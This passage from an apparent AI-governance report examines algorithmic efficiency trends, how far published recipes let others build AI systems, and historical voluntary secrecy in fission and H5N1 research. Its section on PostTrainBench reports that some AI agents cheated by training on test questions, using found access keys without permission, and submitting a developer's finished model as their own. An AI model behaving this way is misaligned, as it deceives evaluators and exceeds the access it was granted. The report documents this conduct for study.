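These lines imply very different rates, from a factor of 2 a year to a factor of 30,000, and several rest on only two or three models. Scher's best guess is 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. A critic in the discussion below the post suspected that a few wastefully trained models had produced the result. Scher removed them and got 16 and 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, since newer developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, but agreed that a factor of three was too low for catch-up. Their forecasts for the following year were close, at factors of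 about 20 and 13.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and this comparison is easier to interpret than the fitted lines. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks, although Alibaba had trained it with about a tenth of the compute. But it cost more to run, because it generated far more text while working out an answer. The saving in training was therefore partly offset by extra computing during use, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count. Governing chips can still cover that computing, because users need chips for it.

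| Estimate | Factor g per year | Compute after three years, from 10^26 FLOP | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

The 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP in the last row would cost less than $1,000 at DeepSeek's cost per operation, which is a reason to distrust long projections. Scher's figures describe two unusual years in which developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering, and such a change may not happen every two years.

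Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article in the organization's opinion newsletter, gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. It stresses that the evidence is poor, because companies rarely disclose their training compute and most estimates hardly cover post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that even the estimates that seem to agree, at a factor of three or four a year, measure different things, such as the compute for training and the price of running a model. A regulator can reasonably assume that the requirement falls severalfold each year, but has no basis for writing a particular rate into law.

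### The best-funded developers gain too

Cheaper training does not by itself let small developers overtake large ones. Pilz and colleagues describe the performance p that a developer gets for an investment of i dollars as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Over time the same performance costs less, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same money also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and a developer who spends more gets more of it.

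They illustrate this with a large company, a mid-sized one and an individual, all of whom want some "Capability X" that none of them can afford at first. As efficiency improves, the large company can afford it, then the mid-sized one, then the individual. By that time the large company has something better. In practice its lead is probably larger than this suggests, because the biggest developers have also raised their spending faster than the rest. The lead shrinks only when extra performance stops being useful. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress gave little advantage.

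This is a good reply to the claim that supervising the largest developers is pointless, because new dangers will probably appear in their models first and officials can look for them there. It is a weaker reply to the worry about thresholds, because the individual still has Capability X even if the large company is ahead. If X is help with making a toxin, the company's better model may not produce an antidote.

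The leader's advantage does delay other groups. By the formula above, a group with a hundredth of the leader's compute can reproduce the leader's result after about four years if g = 3, or about two and a half if g = 6, provided its budget stays the same and it has access to the same methods. Pilz and colleagues consider this delay the critical period for preparing defenses. Publishing the weights ends the delay at once for everyone with the hardware to run them, while publishing the method shortens it only for people who could afford the training run.

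### Some of the largest gains depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that a better algorithm saves everyone the same proportion of compute. They trained small language models with components removed or replaced, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most improvements to the transformer since 2017 each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combining their results with published estimates for what they could not test, they found that the total gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023 was less than a factor of 100, compared with 22,000 in an earlier study of historical models.

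Much of the difference may come from improvements that cut compute by a larger factor in larger training runs. One is the transformer, which replaced the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, as the usual architecture. In the experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach one level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training runs of 2023, at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and got a factor of 352. A further factor of 3.7 came from Chinchilla scaling, a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. Together these gains multiply to roughly 3,360, so their shares should be compared using logarithms. On that basis, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of the total.

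If this is right, people with very little compute have gained much less from published algorithms than the headline rates suggest. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 20-fold gain, approximately, over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware. They add that limits on compute might then slow algorithmic progress itself, which would make controls on chips more powerful than critics suppose. (How much compute researchers need to discover new methods is a separate question.) *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case, in which a better algorithm doesn't help a developer who lacks the compute to exploit it.

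That paper treats the bias toward large scale as conclusively shown, but these experiments don't show it conclusively. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI's newsletter objects to projecting from such runs across several more powers of ten. The experiments also leave out post-training, differences in data, and any innovation after 2023.

The reply also applies to fewer builders than it seems to. The builders who missed most of the gains were working at around 10^16 FLOP. A company that trains a model with 10^24 FLOP is far below a threshold of 10^26 but uses a hundred million times more compute than those builders, and on this account it would get nearly the full benefit of the transformer. Scale dependence is a reason to worry less about hobbyists who want to train a large model from scratch, but it offers little reassurance about a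 well-funded company or a small state.

Gundlach and colleagues give a good reason not to project past rates of progress forward. A series of ever larger modern models appears to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, because the advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same series has a constant advantage of about twofold and therefore shows no yearly progress. Everyone has already switched to transformers, so that gain cannot lower the cost of today's capabilities again. Scher's figures are less exposed to this objection because his data begin in 2023, when the leading language models were already transformers, so something other than that switch must explain most of the progress he measured.

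### How much of the gain is data?

Better data is the most likely source of the improvement. Epoch AI's newsletter compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, the newer recipe would be about a million times more efficient, but the architectures do not look different enough to explain that. The newsletter attributes most of the improvement to data. Early developers trained on web text with little cleaning, while later ones filter it heavily and add text that other models generate for training. Leading companies now spend billions of dollars on data.

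In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested this on a small scale. They compared the changes in model design between GPT-2 and the open model OLMo-2 with the changes in public data over a similar period. The older data collection, OpenWebText, contained about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer one, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its makers trained a program to select the text most likely to improve a model. Data accounted for more of the improvement than design did, although Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Gundlach and colleagues are more cautious about data, citing a comparison in which most historical web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

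If data accounts for most of the efficiency gains, restricting papers on algorithms would slow progress less than the efficiency figures imply. Companies such as DeepSeek already guard their data closely and can continue to do so without a new law. But techniques for filtering web text are ideas that anyone can publish, and the OpenWebText and UltraFineWeb datasets are free to download. Some of the data that lowers the cost of training is therefore as impossible to recall as a published method. Some of the remaining data comes from distillation, which depends on access to someone else's model.

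### Beyond compute, or toward uses

In a Cambridge dissertation written in July 2024 and published that December, Kembery concludes that governance has to reach beyond compute. He thinks current policy is based on the assumption that a dangerous model will be large, expensive and easy to see. He lists five developments that could undermine this assumption: small models, models that their makers hide from regulators, improvements added to existing models, training spread over many scattered computers, and open weights. He also cites an American think tank's projection that the price of a given capability falls a thousandfold in five years. On that trend, training a small model like Microsoft's Phi-3 would cost about $83 in 2029.

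He proposes that governments also oversee decentralized computing, control access to models, and help secure algorithms and data against theft. He concedes that these measures also have limits and that excessive regulation could entrench the values of a few powerful institutions. The proposal is most convincing for things that are still secret. A guarded network can protect an unpublished algorithm or a file of weights, but a government trying to control a published algorithm still faces the same difficulties.

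Others would apply controls where someone tries to do harm. Pilz and colleagues, who favor oversight of large computing clusters, also recommend such controls for capabilities that have already spread. Someone who learns from a model how to make a dangerous virus still needs laboratory equipment and, in many cases, DNA made to order. Companies that make DNA can check each order against known pathogen sequences and refuse suspicious customers. The check works the same way whether the customer learned the method from a large model, a small one or a textbook.

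It also covers a gap in compute thresholds that is unrelated to falling costs. Pilz and colleagues report that AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. They warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Thresholds aimed at large language models would not apply to such tools.

Rules about uses are hard to enforce when a harmful use gives regulators little to restrict. A person who writes malicious software with a model's help, for example, does not have to order any materials. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the large developers could use their stronger models to find and repair weaknesses in software before others exploit them, but this depends on the defenders staying ahead. The safeguards against manipulation by AI might be worse than a rule about chips, since officials or companies might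 have to monitor private messages to detect it. If a model could escape human control, a rule about what people may do with it would come too late. Pilz and colleagues write that governments might then have to limit the development of such models, and that a pause among developers would work only while few of them could build one.

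## How far does a published recipe take someone who wants to build the system?

Those who argue over publishing AI methods usually assume that a reader with the recipe can build the system. People have examined the same assumption about nuclear weapons for sixty years, and the evidence is mixed.

### Three physicists and a library

In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design an atomic bomb from public sources. It wanted to see whether a few capable people with no weapons experience could produce a credible design, as the next country to seek the bomb (the "Nth country") would have to. Both men had just finished their doctorates, and Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Robert Selden, another recent graduate, joined them in March 1965.

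Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, sets out the rules. The physicists could use any unclassified publication and ask for help with calculations. They sent technical questions in writing to a committee of the laboratory's senior staff, so that nobody could give away a secret by looking surprised. The committee also stood in for the imaginary country's workshops and test sites by supplying the results of experiments the physicists proposed. The physicists had to assume that any material could be made into any shape.

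They finished a first complete design in December 1965 and a final one in 1966. The work took three person-years over two and a half years. They had chosen the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was more interesting, and they thought they could have finished the simpler one much sooner. In April 1967 the laboratory tested the final design hypothetically.

Opinions of the result differ. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, released papers in which officials call the experiment a success. A 1967 State Department notice calls the design "workable". Decades later, Dobson recalled being told that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. But two Livermore scientists who reviewed the design in 1967 thought confidence in its predicted power was unwarranted.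 Their calculations, which used programs the physicists did not have, gave different values for some of the design's numbers.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, concludes that nothing released by then showed the design would have worked, and guesses at a yield of a few kilotons "if anything". He notes that only the three physicists seemed to believe in it. The newer papers show that officials clearly believed in it too. Whether it would have worked is still unsettled, because censors removed almost everything an outsider would need to check.

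Even if the design was good, the experiment covered only part of the job. The laboratory estimated that a reactor and processing plants to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million, and that running them would take several hundred people and $10 million a year. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis adds chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions able to manage a large construction project, and he calls his list incomplete. The three physicists also got answers to their requests from experienced weapon designers, whose help a real country might lack. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates.

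### Could the world forget how to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that designing a bomb depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that, if all design stopped and the designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an important though qualified sense. Nuclear physics textbooks would survive, but a later generation would have to reinvent much of the craft instead of copying it.

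The essay's first evidence is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. According to the version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, physicists understood the idea of the bomb well by early 1943, and some thought the rest would be easy. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 18 scientists and 25 assistants and secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists had underestimated problems such as casting high explosive without cracks and shaping plutonium, a metal nobody had handled in quantity before.

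MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. By the 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs left out important physics. They considered a prediction within 25 percent of the measured power "pretty good". A new designer needed five years to become useful. One interviewee tried to write down what he knew in a classified textbook but gave up.

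The third body of evidence is the record of countries that tried to copy the atomic bomb. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, also took longer than the Americans.

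The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it seems, because the country was in ruins and had to build a plutonium industry from nothing, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. The interviews may overstate the role of experience, because designers who feared a ban on nuclear tests had reason to stress how much they relied on it. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves concede that later builders know from earlier programs how hard the task is, that they can borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons, and that a crude bomb may need much less craft than a modern one.

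The last concession largely reconciles the two accounts. Livermore asked its physicists for a paper design that would probably work and did not require them to build anything. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had to guarantee the performance of a compact weapon they could seldom test. A reader of published science may therefore get close to the first standard and remain far from the second. In AI, too, how far a published recipe takes a builder is likely to depend on whether they want a system that works or one as good as the leaders have.

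### From bombs to language models

Builders of AI models get much more feedback than bomb designers did. A bomb designer might wait years for a nuclear test, which then destroyed the nearest instruments. Engineers can watch a model's error throughout training, and if they doubt a line in a paper, they can try it on a small model the same afternoon. Much of the practical knowledge is also built into free software, so a newcomer can use a method for dividing work among chips without fully understanding it. But small trials miss some failures that appear only when thousands of chips run together for weeks, and few people have supervised such a run.

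The spread of models like GPT-3 shows these difficulties in practice. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Ben Cottier traced what happened next in a series of case studies for the think tank Rethink Priorities, published in December 2022. Several large companies trained comparable models, mostly without releasing them. Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3 and made it available to researchers in May 2022, two years after the paper. A student, by contrast, had produced a rough copy of the much smaller GPT-2 within months. Cottier concluded that limited access to compute had held followers back most, followed by a shortage of people with the necessary engineering skill.

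Meta also published the logbook its engineers kept during the training. It describes at length the broken machines, unstable training and restarts that papers usually omit, so other teams can read some of what had been tacit knowledge. Weapons laboratories published little of this kind of knowledge, which is one reason to expect the skill barrier to fall faster in AI than in weapons development.

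### What separates one developer's models from another's

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, offer a more recent and more systematic test. The three researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they had an estimate of training compute and a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice examination in many academic subjects. They fitted the equation

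ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + 0.79 log₁₀(C) + period + company + remainder,

where y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is the training compute. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Ten times more compute raises it by 0.79, which would take a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the company term captures what one developer does better than small developers with the same compute. The remainder belongs to the individual model.

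Compute explained 32 percent of the differences in performance across all 809 models, and 45 percent among the models of ten major developers. Company-specific advantages explained 14 to 18 percent, and up to 34 percent in narrower comparisons among the major developers. Shared progress explained 3 to 10 percent. Nearly half of the variation across the 809 models was specific to the individual model and not explained by any of these three factors.

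Published methods could still matter a lot despite the small share for shared progress, because the calculation covers only differences between models, and a method that everyone uses cannot produce any. If all 809 models used the transformer, it would contribute nothing to these percentages, though few of the models would exist without it. The period term is more informative. Matching a late model's score would have taken 7.5 times more compute in the first period, which ended in September 2023, than in the last. However, this whole gain appears between the first and second of the three periods, so it does not imply a steady yearly rate.

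At the frontier, compute explains most of a model's performance. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a corrected score of 30 percent, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 85 percent. By the estimates Mertens and colleagues use, GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times more compute than Llama 2 70B. The extra compute alone would have raised the log-odds of the score by 2.9, more than the actual rise of 2.5. Shared progress added 0.7 and company advantage 0.3, but GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to scale. OpenAI has not disclosed the compute behind GPT-4.5, so the figure is an outsider's estimate, but the general pattern held when they removed all such estimates from the data.

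Know-how matters more well below the frontier. Among the major developers, the smallest training run that reached a corrected score of 15 percent shrank by a factor of 50, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and company advantage contributed about equally. This comparison overstates the reduction, though, because Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller one to imitate it, and the larger model's compute isn't counted. Someone who had only the published technique would first need a good model to cut down.

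The company term is the study's closest equivalent to the tacit skill of a weapons laboratory. According to the estimates, Microsoft used compute about 60 times more efficiently than small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. These figures combine secret methods, better data, help from stronger models and plain engineering ability, so they can't show how much an outsider would gain by reading the company's notes. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are also too imprecise to rule out that they had no advantage. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for company and date, a model near the top of the range used compute 41 times more efficiently than one near the bottom.

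The study provides limited evidence about building from scratch. Only 211 base models underlie 770 of the entries, because most developers on the public leaderboard had adapted a model that someone else had trained. Mertens and colleagues credit each adapted model with its base model's compute, which the adapter did not have to pay for. They also left out models that reason at length before answering, which have led the field since the period covered by the data. They largely measured how well people do with a finished model they can download, which is the situation of most builders.

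### Can software supply the missing skill?

If skill is part of the barrier, AI may lower it. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results. *PaperBench* (2025), a test from OpenAI, asked agents to reproduce twenty recent machine-learning papers from scratch. The papers' authors helped write marking schemes that break each paper into a tree of small requirements. As *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains, another language model marks each requirement as met or not, and a weighted sum gives the score. In April 2025 the best agent scored about 21 percent, and human specialists did better on a subset of the papers.

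Agents have improved greatly since then, but good figures on reproducing papers are scarce. At an OpenAI event in June 2026, Gabriel Manso of MIT FutureTech, the research group Mertens and colleagues belong to, described an evaluation in which AI tried to reproduce difficult scientific papers it had never seen. He found that reproduction had recently become possible "for many papers" with the GPT-5 series, according to *What We Learned at the OpenAI Forum on Building the Future* (Pruet, 2026). The account gives no success rate and comes from OpenAI, which sells the models.

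*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that agents are proficient engineers but struggle with the scientific side of replication, where a paper leaves choices open and the reader has to guess what the original researchers did. The study's team drew up 310 tasks from 100 papers, each asking an agent to reproduce a figure. They then trained a model with 27 billion weights to direct an ordinary coding agent, and report that this made the work more rigorous. In effect, they were trying to teach a model the judgment that scientists usually acquire from colleagues.

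AI agents' judgment is weakest when they have no recipe. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes how agents worked on the research questions behind two papers. The papers' human authors then scored the results, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They complained of badly motivated experiments, and one objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. These are only two cases, but they support a distinction between following instructions and deciding what to try. Someone reproducing a published system mostly needs to follow instructions, but also has to decide what to try wherever the recipe has gaps.

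### Agents that train models

*PostTrainBench* (2026) comes closer to the problem of building a system. An agent receives a small base model, one benchmark and ten hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and must find data, choose a method and train the model to do well on that benchmark. Renting the chip at $2 an hour would cost $20, plus the cost of running the agent. The score is a weighted average over several base models and seven benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and medical questions. The developers' own versions of these models, trained to follow instructions, score 51.1 percent.

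Clark, in *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, collects the results since the first tests:

| Date | Agent | Score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 34.1 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 41.8 |
| August 2026 | Locus, software from the company Intology, using Opus 5 | 44.7 |
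| For comparison | The developers' own versions | 51.1 |

Intology also ran a variant without the ten-hour limit. Its software used more than 4,000 hours of chip time, which would cost about $8,000 at the same price. It scored 51.6 percent and beat the developers' version of a small Alibaba model. Clark guesses that agents will pass the developers' average on the standard test before the end of 2026.

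The comparison with the developers is less even than the totals suggest, because an agent can train a model for one benchmark and ignore everything else, while a company has to release a single model that does tolerably well on all of them. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives separate scores for one Alibaba base model with four billion weights. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol raised its average from 4.5 to 36.5 percent, against 44.8 for Alibaba's own version. Agents do best where a program can check the answer. This one beat Alibaba on calling software functions correctly, by 93.5 to 84, but scored only 13.6 against Alibaba's 49.2 on a test of open-ended conversation.

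*PostTrainBench* reports that some agents cheated by training on the test questions, using access keys they had found to generate data without permission, or downloading the developer's finished model and submitting it as their own. Downloading the finished model breaks the rules of the test, but anyone who simply wanted a useful small assistant would do the same. The test is therefore better evidence about how available the skill is than about whether people can now obtain something they could not obtain before.

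The test also covers only post-training, which took a tiny part of the chip time behind DeepSeek-V3. Improving a small model on one chip does not show that an agent can keep thousands of chips running for two months, or notice partway through that the data are bad. No published test measures this, because each attempt would cost millions of dollars.

### Which part of the barrier is shrinking

Few barriers remain for someone who wants to adapt an existing open-weight model. The methods are public, the computing costs tens to thousands of dollars, and agents can do much of the work. A government could not easily cut off access to these agents, because an open-weight model performed almost as well as a closed one in *TrainExplorer*'s comparison. The open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 30.3 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic provides only as a service, averaged 30.8 percent.

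Training a model from scratch to the standard of a few years ago is harder, but the obstacles are shrinking. The largest is money, and better algorithms and data reduce the compute required each year, by a factor that isn't well known. The published recipe also leaves gaps, especially about data, which a builder has to fill by experiment or by training on another model's outputs. Skill is probably a smaller obstacle than money, as it was in Cottier's cases, and AI agents are beginning to replace some of it.

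The barrier to building a frontier system has been rising. The compute used to build the best model grew several thousandfold in the period that Mertens and colleagues studied, and a newcomer with every published paper would still need the chips. Even a well-funded newcomer can't buy chips unless someone will sell them, so export controls constrain this group more than the other two. The leaders also have unpublished methods and data, but the MIT figures suggest that a rival who stole all of these and had a hundredth of the leaders' compute would remain behind.

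Of the four ingredients, skill is changing in the most unusual way. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the ability to build nuclear weapons might be lost because it depends on the skill of people, who retire and die. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to do post-training, using records of agents' work on large numbers of generated exercises. If that succeeds, the skill will be stored in model weights, which people can copy as freely as a paper. Recipes that developers published years ago, when few readers could follow them, would then become more useful to everyone who has kept a copy.

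## Have scientists managed to hold back dangerous results?

Published methods tend to become easier to follow, so the best time to restrict a potentially dangerous result is before it is published. Scientists have sometimes agreed among themselves to withhold such results, without any law requiring it. The best-documented attempts involved nuclear fission research in 1939 and 1940, two bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012, and a study of AI-designed proteins in 2025.

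### Fission in 1939: an appeal that failed

Leo Szilard wanted secrecy in nuclear physics before there were many dangerous results to hide. He patented his idea of a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart's 1976 article *Scientists with a secret*, which draws on the physicists' letters and on interviews, reports that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. Szilard had expected this response. He wrote that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late to act, the same dilemma that Collingridge described forty-five years later.

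The discovery of fission at the end of 1938 gave Szilard a real case. A uranium nucleus that splits may release neutrons. If an average of k of them split another nucleus, a single fission leads to k^n fissions in the nth round. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows very fast if k is well above 1. Many neutrons escape or are absorbed by other atoms, so each fission has to release considerably more than one for the reaction to grow. In early 1939 nobody knew how many it released, and Szilard wanted whoever found out to keep the number secret.

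Szilard put this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming it would happen and taking precautions. In February Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. But he said only that he might later send a telegram asking for secrecy, and a letter from Fermi two days afterwards didn't mention the subject. No telegram came in the following weeks, and in March the Paris group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

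The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to wait. Szilard and another refugee, Victor Weisskopf, then telegraphed a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that the date of receipt proved who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back its papers. Niels Bohr cooperated too, although he doubted that a bomb was feasible or that anyone could hide important results from military experts.

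Joliot-Curie refused. "My opinion is to publish now," he telegraphed in April. He disliked secrecy on principle. His group doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as it knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which it expected sooner than bombs. It also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway, and it had seen an American news release that wrongly credited the Washington group with already finding the neutrons.

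Columbia then published as well. On April 22 the Paris group reported between three and four neutrons per fission. The true value is about 2.5, so the group's figure made a chain reaction look easier than it is. Physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Weart thinks Szilard's scheme nearly succeeded. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of the institute's study of Szilard, blames Joliot-Curie's publication for several countries' nuclear weapons programs. Both may overstate what silence could have achieved. By Weart's own chronology, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union independently worked out between June 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor would run if they could find the right material to slow its neutrons. None of them had published this. A pact in the spring of 1939 would probably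 have delayed the official programs by months rather than prevented them, though even that delay could have mattered with a war approaching.

### Fission in 1940: a silence that held

When war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German physicists stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans continued. Szilard asked the new American government committee on uranium to organize secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists for giving up publications that would have established their reputations. The committee did almost nothing. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

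Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own, with detailed calculations for a reactor, but the next result to be withheld mattered more. A reactor needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs hardly any, so graphite, a plentiful form of carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but he complied after a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked him too. Later that year German physicists measured carbon's absorption and got a value that was far too high. They gave up on graphite and tried to use heavy water, which they never had enough of.

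This is the best evidence that scientists ever kept a weapon from anyone by withholding results, but it is uncertain. Publishing the American figure would have shown the Germans their mistake, but Weart claims only that it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Withholding the American figure could help only because the German measurement happened to be wrong.

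In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn common uranium into a new element, now known as plutonium, suitable for a chain reaction. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication. But in June two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the first step of the process Turner had described. They had not noticed that their work had anything to do with fission. A voluntary system depends on authors recognizing the danger in their own results.

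Protests from scientists as far away as Britain settled the matter. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just begun writing to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send any paper on fission to his committee before printing it. The members passed papers around by mail, released the harmless ones and withheld the rest, which Breit expected to publish later with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement and well over a year before the United States entered the war. The government later imposed its own secrecy. Bernstein recalls in *Secrets* that when Glenn Seaborg's group submitted its discovery of plutonium to the *Physical Review*, the details did not appear until after the war.

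By then the general idea had long been public. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) surveys four decades of speculation about harnessing atomic energy before fission was discovered. By the end of 1939 anyone could read that uranium releases neutrons and which kind of uranium splits most readily. The physicists hid the practical routes: graphite, plutonium, and the British finding that a bomb would need only an obtainable amount of the rare isotope uranium-235.

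The silence also revealed that there was a secret. *Loose Talk*, Shapin's (2021) review of Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, opens with a maxim from the fictional civil servant Sir Humphrey Appleby that whoever keeps a secret must also hide the fact of having one. Breit's committee could not do that. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through American journals for reactions to his own work on uranium and found that the leading physicists had stopped writing about fission. He concluded, without help from spies, that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. His letter was not the only warning, since Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

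### The bird flu papers

The next case was H5N1, a bird flu virus that has killed many of the people known to have caught it but spreads poorly from person to person. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on altered forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because flu affects them much as it affects people. The American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice.

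In December the board recommended that the journals print the conclusions and leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Paul Keim, the board's chair, wrote in *The NSABB Recommendations* that the members had judged that the possible harm of full publication outweighed its benefits. Only selected scientists would get the full information under the plan, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The recommendation was not binding, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for both studies, agreed with it, and both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. In January leading flu researchers announced that they would pause such experiments.

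At the end of March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full and 12 to 6 to let Fouchier publish his data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains why. Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers and given the board data that it had not seen in the autumn. The majority now thought that the altered viruses were not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not help anyone do harm in the near term. It also thought that the results could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and feared that other countries would resent the United States for withholding information useful to public health and might cooperate less in future. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* notes that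 the World Health Organization had advised full publication a month earlier.

The six dissenters read the same manuscript but thought Fouchier's altered viruses did spread between ferrets and appeared to be as dangerous as the strain they came from, which would make the paper directly usable. They also doubted the benefits, since health services could not detect such changes in real time and wild viruses might evolve along other paths. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that NIH's director accepted the majority's view in April. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

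The reversal may show that the review worked, because the board learned more and corrected itself, or that the board retreated under pressure from virologists and foreign governments. Outsiders can't easily tell which, since part of the evidence came in a classified briefing. In either case the board intervened very late, and it said itself that officials should identify such risks early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready to print. Even under the December plan, readers would have learned that the virus could adapt to mammals, and for a competent laboratory that knowledge is a large part of the result.

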